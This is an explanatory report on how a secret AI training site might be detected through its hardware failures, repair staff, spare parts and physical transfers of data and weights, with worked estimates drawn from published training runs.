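# Signs of a secret AI training site in its staff, supplies and data links

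## What a secret AI training site is and what must enter and leave it

A secret training site is an undeclared facility used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models in breach of an international agreement. Such sites are hypothetical for now because no treaty in force limits the size of a training run, but people who draft such treaties worry about them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls undeclared facilities "dark compute" and treats finding them as a critical challenge for any agreement.

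A hidden data center poses a different problem from cheating inside a known one, because the verifier (the state or body that checks whether others keep the agreement) does not know where to send an inspector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, distinguishes undeclared uses of declared data centers from data centers that nobody has declared.

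### What happens in a training run

An AI model is a very long calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. The weights are random when training begins. The software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to the next token (a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word), and the software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining. In shorter stages afterward, the model learns to follow instructions or work through problems.

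Specialized chips do the arithmetic. Their computing power is usually measured against the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. An "H100-equivalent" is any hardware with the computing power of one H100. A large run spreads the model over thousands of chips, which continually exchange intermediate results over a fast internal network. A fault in one chip can halt the others, so the software regularly saves the state of the run to disk. This saved state, called a checkpoint, holds the weights and some bookkeeping data, and training can resume from it.

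A training run produces a file of weights, which can be stored on drives that fit in a briefcase. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other chips in another country. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts the size of such files at up to terabytes and calls copying them trivial for anyone with unrestricted access.

### Why a state might hide one

States might limit training because they fear what the largest models could do. Scher and colleagues want to ban runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, so that nobody builds an AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it. The same capability tempts governments to cheat. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the situation without verification to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither wants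 to risk being the only one that stops. A government that suspects its rival of cheating may start a secret project as insurance.

Scher and colleagues believe that everyone loses a race to superintelligence, including a state that cheats to win it. Even if they are right, an agreement has to hold against a government that disagrees with them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore plans for a well-resourced state that sees a strategic benefit in breaking the rules.

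How likely must detection be to stop such a state? *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, takes a condition from cryptography: cheating does not pay when

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

A government that stands to lose ten times what it hopes to gain should hold back once the probability of being caught passes 10 percent. The verifier can therefore deter cheating without being certain to detect it, and can combine several weak methods, since the cheater has to evade all of them. This assumes that the government judges the odds and the stakes realistically, and that other states would penalize it if it were caught.

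### The reference site

A hypothetical site of 100,000 H100-equivalents makes these matters concrete. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for each other, so 40 percent of the peak is a reasonable working assumption:

- 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

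The reference site thus performs 10^26 operations in about a month. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so this is enough to train a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens. The finished model would take up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, and the training text would take up nearly 70 terabytes at around four bytes per token.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, give a power requirement of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a site with 100,000 would need about 100 megawatts. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the site's chips alone would cost about $3 billion.

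Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model of early 2025, took 4 × 10^24 operations, one twenty-fifth of what the reference site could perform in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten collect the limits in four draft agreements, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The reference site would cross the lowest limit in seven hours and the highest in a little over nine months. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make the site illegal even before it was switched on, because it forbids more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored facilities.

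It is still not an extreme case, since Baker and colleagues observed that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Violations can also be much smaller. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find clusters that small. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more hardware, which gives a verifier something to look for.

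### Air gaps, private links and the internet

A facility has an air gap when its computers have no network connection to the outside world. People also use the term loosely for any closed network, but the difference matters for detection.

A site with a complete air gap has no network traffic to intercept, so people must carry every dataset, software update and set of weights in or out on a storage device. These couriers have names and travel records that investigators could trace instead. AI Frontiers describes how such a site might look, as a fortified data center with thick concrete walls, in some cases underground, modeled on the sealed rooms where American defense organizations handle classified material.

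A private link connects the site only to other secret sites. The state might run it over dark fiber, which is optical cable leased without transmission equipment so that the customer can install its own. Such a site has no internet connection, but it isn't truly air-gapped. A state might want this link for distributed training, in which several data centers train one model. Scher and Thiergart mention groups of 5,000 chips that could carry out a large run together, and twenty such groups would equal the reference site. It is still unclear whether training works well when split into groups that small. Harack and colleagues assume, in a deliberately pessimistic scenario, that it will work with little loss of efficiency. Each building would then draw less power and shed less heat, but twenty buildings would need staff and supplies, and somebody would have to build and repair the cable route.

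An ordinary internet connection is convenient because engineers can download data directly and work from another city. It also lets the site pass for a commercial data center. But the network companies that carry the traffic can measure it, and foreign intelligence services can try to intercept it or break in.

### What crosses the boundary

A state that has buried the building and disguised its power supply still has to move five things across the boundary.

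| Flow | What moves | When | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and spares | Servers and network equipment, then replacements for failed parts | Before the run and throughout it | Manufacturers, resellers, freight companies, customs officers |
| Data in | Text, images, code and training software | Mostly before pretraining | Operators of the websites that supply the data, data vendors, network companies or couriers |
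| Weights out | The finished model, sometimes checkpoints | Mostly at the end | Network companies or couriers, and later anyone who meets the model in use |
| People | Builders, engineers, technicians, guards | Every day | Colleagues, relatives, neighbors, former employers, intelligence services |
| Money | Payment for all of the above | From before construction | Banks, suppliers, auditors, budget officials |

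*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains how some of these observers could help. Customs records might show a region importing far more high-performance chips than its declared facilities need. Banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Employees, contractors and local residents might report what they have seen. The paper adds that these sources could miss a site because chips that a country makes for itself never pass through customs, shell companies can hide the buyer, and a small, secretive organization has fewer insiders who might talk.

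Many of the observers in the table live under the authority of the state that is cheating. Its customs officers and bankers may see everything and report it only to their own government. The verifier can ask or compel a foreign chip reseller, a website operator abroad or a bank in a third country to share what they know. To learn what observers inside the cheating state know, it needs a recruited agent, an intercepted message or someone willing to leave and talk.

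The flow of weights is the easiest to do without. A state could run the finished model inside the site and send out only its answers. Baker and colleagues note that a violator who keeps a model within one organization, for example to speed up further AI research, delays the effects that outsiders might notice. The site has no comparable way to do without people and spare parts while its machines are running.

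### When a trace counts as evidence

A signature is an observable trace that makes a hidden activity more likely than an innocent one. Its strength is a ratio:

probability of the trace at a secret site ÷ probability of the trace at an innocent site.

After seeing a trace, the verifier multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio. A ratio near one barely changes the odds, however striking the trace looks.

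A cooling tower is stronger evidence of a secret site on a small building than on a large one. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from a US government survey, 43 percent of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of buildings that size or smaller. If every secret site had a tower, finding one would multiply the odds of a secret site by 33 for a smaller building and by 2.3 for a large one. Even on a small building, a tower alone is far from proof. If one small building in 100,000 were a secret site, finding a tower would raise its odds to about one in 3,000.

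Several traces together can be stronger evidence than one, provided that they are independent. A lawful AI data center also has large coolers, a steady electrical load, deliveries of servers and a specialist staff, all for the same reason. These traces are therefore strong evidence that a site is not a warehouse, but they do almost nothing to distinguish a secret AI data center from a lawful one. That leaves the missing declaration, or some practice that no commercial operator would want, such as forbidding engineers to tell their families where they work. Cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, which is not far below the capacity of the reference site.

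Signatures also differ in whether they reveal that a site exists, where it is, or what it is for. Chips that left the factory but turn up at no declared facility suggest that a site exists, but not where. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, while *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes investigators could trace 98.5 percent. An unexplained load on the power grid gives a location but not a purpose. A copy of the weights proves the purpose but may not show where the site is. A person who worked there could supply all three, but people can lie or misunderstand what they saw, so the verifier will want physical evidence from the location they name.

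### Where current proposals use this evidence

Most proposals start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking them through the supply chain, which is narrow and easy to monitor, to searching for secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the permitted amount of computing shrinks. Satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, though that figure comes from a single open analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding them. Under active concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Evidence from people is meant to help detect what satellites miss. Three of the six verification layers in the RAND paper rely on it: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, supplier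 records and financial audits as supplements, because each is either too narrow or too easy to evade. They also consider the reliability of the personnel layers uncertain, because it depends heavily on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Scher lists whistleblowers first among his measures against covert projects, and adds that chips and data centers are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs, and so the number who could talk, while *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important by filling other channels with noise and disinformation.

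## Meta's Llama 3 run: hardware failures, spare parts and repair staff

AI chips break often, so a training site needs replacements and people to fit them long after the first delivery of hardware. The best early record of how often they break comes from Meta, which trained its language model Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of pretraining. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected.

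### Why one failed chip stops the others

The chips have to exchange results at the end of every training step before any of them can begin the next, so one unresponsive chip keeps thousands of others waiting. Software then has to find the faulty server, replace it in the job with another, reconnect the chips, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, timed these stages at Meta. Getting a replacement from the company's general pool of machines could take five minutes, so operators can keep a few servers on standby instead. Reconnecting 16,000 chips took 17 seconds, while reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. A full restart at the largest scale took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would spend only 44 percent of its time training. To reduce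 the lost time, the team divided the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model, so that a failure takes one group offline while the others keep training. This raised the time spent training to 80 percent.

The reference site's 29-day run would take 36 days at 80 percent and 66 days at 44 percent. A government without Meta's engineers could still finish the run, but it would have to keep the site hidden for an extra month.

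The Llama 3 run was smaller and spent more than 90 percent of its time training. Software nearly always restarted the run without help, so it needed significant manual intervention only three times. That figure does not count repairs to broken servers, which people still had to deal with.

### Which faults need a person

Most of the unexpected interruptions began in the GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do the arithmetic).

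| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11.5% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13.4% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Other server parts, such as network cards and drives | 21 | 5.0% |
| Communication timeouts of unknown cause | 7 | 1.7% |

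Meta's table lists the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent of the total, which is an arithmetic error. With the correct share, all GPU faults together make up 64 percent instead of the published 58.7 percent.

A "faulty GPU" does not always need replacing. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s (the generation after the H100), sorts the error codes from Nvidia's software by remedy. Some memory errors only require restarting the program. A failed link between two chips requires resetting the chip, and a chip that has vanished from its server's list of devices requires a reboot. Software can do all of this. If the fault returns, a technician steps in, and the work is often simple. Nscale, a data center operator, cites pushing a loose component back into its socket and swapping an optical transceiver, the plug that connects a fiber cable. Its system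 sends the technician to the exact hall, rack and slot. The technician does not need to know what the machines are computing, which is useful for a secret site.

Other faults take an expert to diagnose. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined a month of large jobs at the Chinese owner of TikTok. They found 62 cases in which a program had tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to use. A broken chip can cause this, but in 41 of the cases the cause was the engineers' own code. Chips that make arithmetic mistakes without reporting an error are a worse problem. In a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case the visible symptom was a sudden jump in 32 of the model's two trillion weights.

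A commercial operator can let specialists log in from another city to solve such problems, but an air-gapped site has to house the specialists or send its error logs out by courier.

### From 16,384 chips to 100,000

The 419 unexpected interruptions come to 7.8 a day. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, the reference site would have about 47 a day, or one every half hour. Other clusters give different answers:

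| Basis | Interruptions a day at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, scaled up | 29 |
| Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, scaled up | 47 |
| Lablup's 504 B200s, scaled up | 61 |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 80 |

The first row assumes eight chips to a server, the usual arrangement. Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3, so the company had become better at avoiding them. Yet the same engineers put the rate for 100,000 chips at 80 interruptions a day, nearly three times as many per chip as in the 32,000-GPU run. The network may explain part of the gap, since a cluster of that size spans several buildings and its signals cross more switches. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) projects one failure every 14 minutes for 131,072 GPUs, almost the same rate per chip as the engineers' figure. That projection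 also relies on Meta's data, so it is weak confirmation.

Scaling up from small jobs can overestimate how often a large run will fail. According to *TrainMover* (2024), Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours before a failure. If the failure rate rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, a job on 16,000 GPUs would fail every half hour, but the Llama 3 run averaged 2.7 hours between interruptions of all kinds. The smaller jobs and the Llama 3 run used different clusters, and operators take more care over a flagship run than over everyday research.

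The failure rate assumed for a single part matters just as much. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour even if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that only 0.057 percent of such links failed per month at the Chinese company Alibaba. At that rate, 100,000 links would have about two failures a day, compared with about 55 under the five-year assumption. The Lablup row is the least reliable in the table because it rests on 17 failures in 55 days. It also overstates failures at the reference site, which would need fewer than half as many B200s as H100s for the same computing power.

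Some interruptions don't require replacing a chip, so the number of replacements needs a separate estimate. The 148 faulty GPUs and 72 memory faults in the Llama 3 run correspond to about 9 percent of the chips per year. At the reference site, that would mean 9,000 replacements a year, or 25 a day. This is an upper bound for those two causes, because a reset fixes some chips and others fail several times before anyone removes them. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. However, including the remaining GPU faults raises the rate to 11 percent, and the estimate leaves out chips that fail while idle or on standby, since they never interrupt a run.

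Failure rates could rise as chips age, and 54 days of Llama 3 data cannot show how often H100s fail in their fourth year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that about 30 percent of chips fail each year, based on the American supercomputer Titan, whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average. Titan ran from 2012 to 2019, and some of its GPUs failed much earlier than expected, so it is a pessimistic guide to modern hardware.

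### What newer hardware has changed

Operators now lose less time to each failure. Wan and colleagues kept a job on 9,600 GPUs training for 97 percent of a three-month period. Their software removes a whole group of suspect machines without waiting to find the exact fault, then continues on standbys that have already run self-tests. The cloud company CoreWeave claims in *What Comes Next* that it has lengthened the average time between failures about tenfold. The same improvement on the Llama 3 rate would give the reference site five interruptions a day, but CoreWeave is describing its own product.

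The parts that fail have also changed since the Llama 3 run. In Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, outright computing faults in the GPU fell to 7.4 percent of interruptions. Devices on the server's internal data connections rose from a negligible share to 18 percent, and a firmware bug increased solid-state drive failures. Spares stocked in proportion to the Llama 3 failures would have been the wrong mix for this run.

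Nvidia's GB200 rack also packs more chips into one unit, joining 72 of them through a copper backplane, a panel of connectors at the back. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the backplane was unreliable even after long testing, and that nobody had yet completed a large training run on these racks. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that replacing a single part meant switching off the entire rack, Tom's Hardware reported. The next generation, called Rubin, is meant to keep running while parts are replaced. Huang also claims that installation takes five minutes instead of two hours because the new racks have no internal cables, hoses or fans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*. If these improvements hold up in daily use, a secret site with Rubin racks will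 need fewer technicians than one with H100s.

### How many people the site needs

Estimating repair staff from failure rates takes some assumptions. If the reference site has 47 interruptions a day, about 78 percent of them come from hardware, as Meta reported for its own run, and every hardware fault needs a visit, staff would make about 37 visits a day. A rough lower figure comes from *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a simulation of a cluster with 4,096 servers. Its default settings are hypothetical and have automated repair handling 80 percent of failed servers and people handling the rest. Applied to all 47 interruptions, that split would mean about nine visits a day.

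If each visit takes two people two hours, and a technician spends six hours of each eight-hour shift at the racks, the site needs two to eight technicians per shift. Filling one post day and night takes about five employees, allowing for leave and illness, so the site needs 10 to 40 technicians in total.

A load of 100 megawatts also needs constant supervision. During the Llama 3 run, power use could change suddenly by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or resumed together. Keeping two electricians, two cooling mechanics and a control-room operator on every shift would take 25 people. Another 15 could look after the network, the storage system and the spare-parts store during the day.

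| Group | On each shift | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware technicians | 2–8 | 10–40 |
| Electrical, cooling and control-room staff | 5 | 25 |
| Network, storage, stores and supervision | Day shift only | 15 |
| Total | | 50–80 |

The total leaves out guards, cooks and the researchers who design the model. It would reach about 110 people at Meta's rate of 80 interruptions a day. It would also rise with faults that never stop a run, such as a broken fan or the loss of one of two power supplies. An inexperienced crew would need more help, since automatic retries rescued only four of 12 interrupted sessions in Lablup's cluster. A crew with unfamiliar hardware would also need more help. *SIGMA* (2025) describes training models on newly released chips, with frequent interruptions at first. As the engineers automated detecting and isolating faults, the share of chips available rose from 86.3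 percent in the first month to 98.3 percent in the last.

Training clusters also rely on outside engineers. Five organizations, including Nvidia's Korean branch and the maker of the storage system, jointly ran Lablup's cluster. They had to work together to diagnose a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of the failures required repair by the vendor.

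A secret site can train its own staff to replace a tray, but it will probably also have faults that only the manufacturer can repair. A state that makes its own chips can order the manufacturer to help and keep quiet. A state that relies on smuggled foreign chips has to manage without that help or find contractors, who may give an intelligence service access to the site.

### What happens to a broken part

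Once software has isolated a server and a reset has failed, a technician replaces the faulty unit with a spare kept on site. According to RDP, a hardware vendor writing for Indian customers, work on newer liquid-cooled racks involves trays of 30 to 60 kilograms, lifting gear and a leak check after every intervention. RDP warns that a spare held up at customs can turn a four-hour repair into a two-week outage. It sells such equipment and so has a reason to stress this risk, but the risk explains why any large operator, lawful or not, would keep spares close by.

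Operators normally return a broken part under warranty to its maker. Doing this with smuggled chips would be reckless, since the maker could compare the serial number with its sales records. Techzine's *Illegal Nvidia chips repaired en masse in China* notes that the United States bans the export of H100s to China and that Nvidia cannot service them there. About a dozen small companies in China do the repairs instead, according to a Reuters report carried in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One of them repairs up to 500 Nvidia chips a month and tests them in a room with 256 servers, The Decoder reports. Another repairs up to 200 a month and charges about 10 percent of a chip's original price.

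The reference site could have up to 750 faulty chips a month, more than those two companies can repair together. A customer of that size would stand out unless the site split its orders among many shops or built its own workshop. Repair would still be much cheaper than replacement. H100 servers cost about $190,000 in 2025, according to Patel and Nishball, or nearly $24,000 per chip. Replacing 9,000 chips a year would cost about $214 million, while repairing them at a tenth of the price would cost about $21 million, if all of them were repairable.

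The site could also store its failed chips instead of sending them to a scrapyard, where an outsider might read the labels. At ten liters per boxed chip, a year's worth would take up 90 cubic meters, less than the volume of two long shipping containers.

Incoming parts are not much easier to notice from outside. Even 25 chips a day amount to about three servers, which fit in a van. Satellite images would reveal little, and the same van would not be suspicious at a declared data center. A supplier that keeps receiving orders for H100 parts from, say, a furniture warehouse has much better evidence.

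### Spares, dead chips and robots

A government could avoid repeat orders by buying all its spares before the site opens. Enough servers to replace 9,000 chips would add 7 percent to the $3 billion cost of the site's chips, and whole servers would also provide drives, network cards and power supplies. Three years of spares at the same rate would cost about $640 million. If the chips aged as badly as Titan's, the bill would be over $2 billion and the stock would be nearly as large as the site itself. The state would also have to acquire these extra chips without being detected, while the verifier may be looking for missing ones.

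Ordinary operators keep far smaller reserves because they expect repaired machines to come back. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a cluster that had four spares for 60 and hardware trouble almost every week. In a simulation by Pattabiraman and colleagues, a few dozen spares were enough for 4,096 servers.

Leaving dead chips in place saves labor but wastes working ones, because a standard server holds eight chips and the whole server may drop out of the run if one dies. If the 9 percent of chips that fail each year fail at random and none can be recovered, 6 percent of the servers would have at least one dead chip after a 29-day run. After the nine and a half months that the site needs for 10^27 operations, 45 percent would. Failures tend to cluster in a few bad servers, so the real losses should be smaller. Even so, a crew could go a month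 without making repairs, but over most of a year it would have to open the servers and combine the surviving chips.

Extra capacity can make up for some of the losses. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied failures on an American supercomputer and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more capacity to absorb them. For the reference site, that means 5,000 to 20,000 additional chips, costing $120 million to $475 million. To take over at once, these chips also have to be powered and cooled while idle.

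Even free robots would replace only the 10 to 40 technicians who swap parts. Robots have no wages, families or foreign contacts, but the site would need a new supplier and would have new machines to maintain. Rubin's simpler racks might save almost as many people without robots. The site would still need electricians, cooling mechanics and the specialists who look for corrupted numbers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes power problems that made its entire fleet unusable several times, and a robot that changes trays would not have helped.

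## Hard drives flown to Malaysia: moving data and model weights by hand

Training data and finished models take up far less room than spare parts, and people can carry them on hard drives, so a training site can do without a network connection. In March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, and copied the data onto rented servers. The company wanted access to American chips and was not hiding a site of its own. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal that June, describes the trip without naming the company.

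With the US export ban in force and smuggling now harder, the company rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. If each held eight H100s, that would be 2,400 chips, about one-fortieth of the reference site. At 40 percent of their peak, they would take 12 days to pass 10^24 operations, the lowest limit in the draft agreements.

Before the flight, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks improving the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be hard once the data had left the country. The travelers later brought home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

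Accounts differ on how much data they carried. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives 80 terabytes per drive, or 4.8 petabytes (4,800 terabytes) in all. The original report by Huang and Lin says "The drives contained 80 terabytes", which most naturally means all 60 drives together. That averages 1.3 terabytes per drive, an ordinary size for a portable one. No conventional hard drive on sale in early 2025 held even 40 terabytes. Each person could physically have carried 80 terabytes, but nothing in the original report suggests it.

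The best reading is still that the engineers carried 80 terabytes in total, though one detail fits a larger load better. They chose to fly because sending the data over the internet could have taken months, but 80 terabytes take only about a week at one gigabit per second. A two-month transfer would mean a speed of about 120 megabits per second, which is slow for a data center, although a connection across China's border could well be that slow.

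### How the trip became known

Huang and Lin rely on people involved in the plans and on a corporate registry document. They mention no discovery by customs officers, Nvidia or any government.

The registry document existed because the company had tried to avoid a different check. In July 2024 it had used the same data center through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began to audit the end users of their chips more strictly, and late that year the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Using the Malaysian entity may have made an audit less likely, but registering it created a record outside China that journalists could read.

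The Wall Street Journal reported the March trip three months later, when the engineers were already home and it was too late to interrupt the training. The company had first used the data center nearly a year before the report, long enough for the reference site to have finished its 29-day run several times.

The people who talked probably also had less to fear than workers at a secret site. Jacobs, relaying Financial Times reporting in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, writes that US rules at the time let data center operators outside China buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Singapore and Malaysia on chips rented this way. In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the country's Strategic Trade Act, according to Bernama, the national news agency.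 The ministry was still checking whether anyone had broken another local law.

Both countries have since tightened their rules. The United States introduced stricter licensing for Southeast Asia in November 2026, and Malaysia told data centers with advanced chips to comply, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* adds that the new rules are also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power remotely in the covered countries. Anyone arranging a similar trip now would have more reason to keep quiet about it.

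### How large the cargo is

At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up 60 terabytes. The reference site's training run needs nearly 70 terabytes, so the suitcases that went to Malaysia could have held the text for a site with forty times as many chips. Extra chips process the same text faster but don't increase the amount of data to carry. Ordinary compression shrinks text to about a third of its size, so 60 terabytes would fit on a single large drive.

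Pictures and video need more space. A billion images at 200 kilobytes each take up 200 terabytes. A million hours of video at five megabits per second, a modest quality, take up 2.25 petabytes. A secret project to train a model for programming or scientific reasoning might leave out most of the video.

The finished weights are much smaller than the data, at two terabytes for the reference site's trillion-weight model. A full checkpoint of the same model is several times larger. In a common arrangement, it holds a two-byte working copy of each weight and a more precise four-byte copy. It also holds two running averages of past adjustments, at four bytes each, which the software uses to decide how far to shift the weight next. That makes 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for the whole model. Using the model requires only the two-terabyte working copy, so the full checkpoint has to travel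 only if the state wants to continue the training somewhere else.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the size of the model the engineers brought home. If their results came to 300 gigabytes and were all finished weights, the model had about 150 billion weights. If the results were a full checkpoint, the model had about 21 billion.

| Cargo | Size | Drives of 20 terabytes | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
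|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-weight model | 2 TB | 1 | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| Full checkpoint of that model | 14 TB | 1 | 31 hours | 3 hours |
| 15 trillion tokens of text | 60 TB | 3 | 5.6 days | 13 hours |
| The load flown to Malaysia | 80 TB | 4 | 7.4 days | 18 hours |
| A billion images | 200 TB | 10 | 19 days | 1.9 days |
| A million hours of video | 2.25 PB | 113 | 208 days | 21 days |

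The engineers took 60 drives, although four larger ones could have held the same data. They may have wanted backup copies, or they may have used whatever drives the company had. A verifier therefore cannot assume that the next delivery of this much data will fill four suitcases, or even one.

### Couriers compared with cables

A courier who delivers one petabyte in a day matches a very fast network connection:

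10^15 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 86,400 seconds = 93 gigabits per second.

The petabyte would fit on 50 drives of 20 terabytes, which together weigh about 35 kilograms. But somebody has to fill the drives before the journey and read them afterward. At 250 megabytes per second, a typical hard drive speed, each of these steps takes 22 hours even if all 50 drives work at once. With the one-day delivery, the whole transfer takes nearly three days, and the average speed falls to about 32 gigabits per second.

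Because of this arithmetic, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began offering storage devices in 2015 for moving data to its data centers, including a rugged box called the Snowball. For the largest customers it had the Snowmobile, a truck that held 100 petabytes, according to Open Exam Prep's study guide *AWS Snow Family*. TechRadar's *AWS retires Snowmobile data in a lorry scheme* reports that filling the truck took around ten days at a terabit per second.

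AWS retired the truck in 2024. The journalist Anirban Ghoshal reported that its business customers had come to prefer online transfer, which cost less than using a huge diesel truck. AWS accepted new Snowball customers until November 2025. The latest version of the device holds 210 terabytes, and AWS claimed that customers could move two petabytes a month with Snowballs, an average of about six gigabits per second.

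AWS now directs new customers to DataSync, a service that copies files over a network at up to 10 gigabits per second per task. Those who want to move data physically can hire a partner company such as Seagate or take their own drives to a Data Transfer Terminal, a private room with a very fast connection to Amazon's network. AWS added six locations in February 2026, bringing the total to ten cities, including London, Munich and Tokyo (AWS, 2026). Customers of these terminals have a lawful reason to carry many hard drives across a city.

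Speed would matter less to a secret site than to Amazon's customers. The reference site needs to receive its text only once, and even a one-gigabit connection would deliver it in about six days. Its government might still choose couriers because they leave no network traffic for an intelligence service to intercept. But couriers cannot replace the link between buildings that train one model together, because those buildings must exchange results throughout the run.

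### How often drives must cross the air gap

Lawful closed facilities already receive models by hand. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model, according to Joshua Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running o3 on a classified network.

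Los Alamos needed only a finished model. A site that trains its own needs more deliveries, and the following frequencies are rough estimates.

| What crosses | Direction | Likely size | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset and training software | In | About 70 TB for text | Once, before pretraining |
| Software updates | In | Gigabytes | Anywhere from weekly to almost never |
| New training tasks | In | 10 GB to 10 TB | Every few weeks after pretraining |
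| Evaluation results and error logs | Out | Megabytes to gigabytes | Weekly, or rarely if the researchers live on site |
| Finished weights | Out | 2 TB | Once per model, if at all |

The trip to Malaysia shows how far a team can reduce these crossings. After two months of preparation, it needed only one load of data in and one load of results out. The engineers traveled with the data, so they could deal with problems on the spot. Unlike a team at an air-gapped site, though, they could presumably download small fixes, because a commercial data center has an internet connection.

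Software updates are the easiest transfers to avoid. Meta paused its Llama 3 run to update firmware, but an isolated site has less need to patch security holes and could keep the versions it started with. It would then have to tolerate any bugs or wait for a courier to bring a fix.

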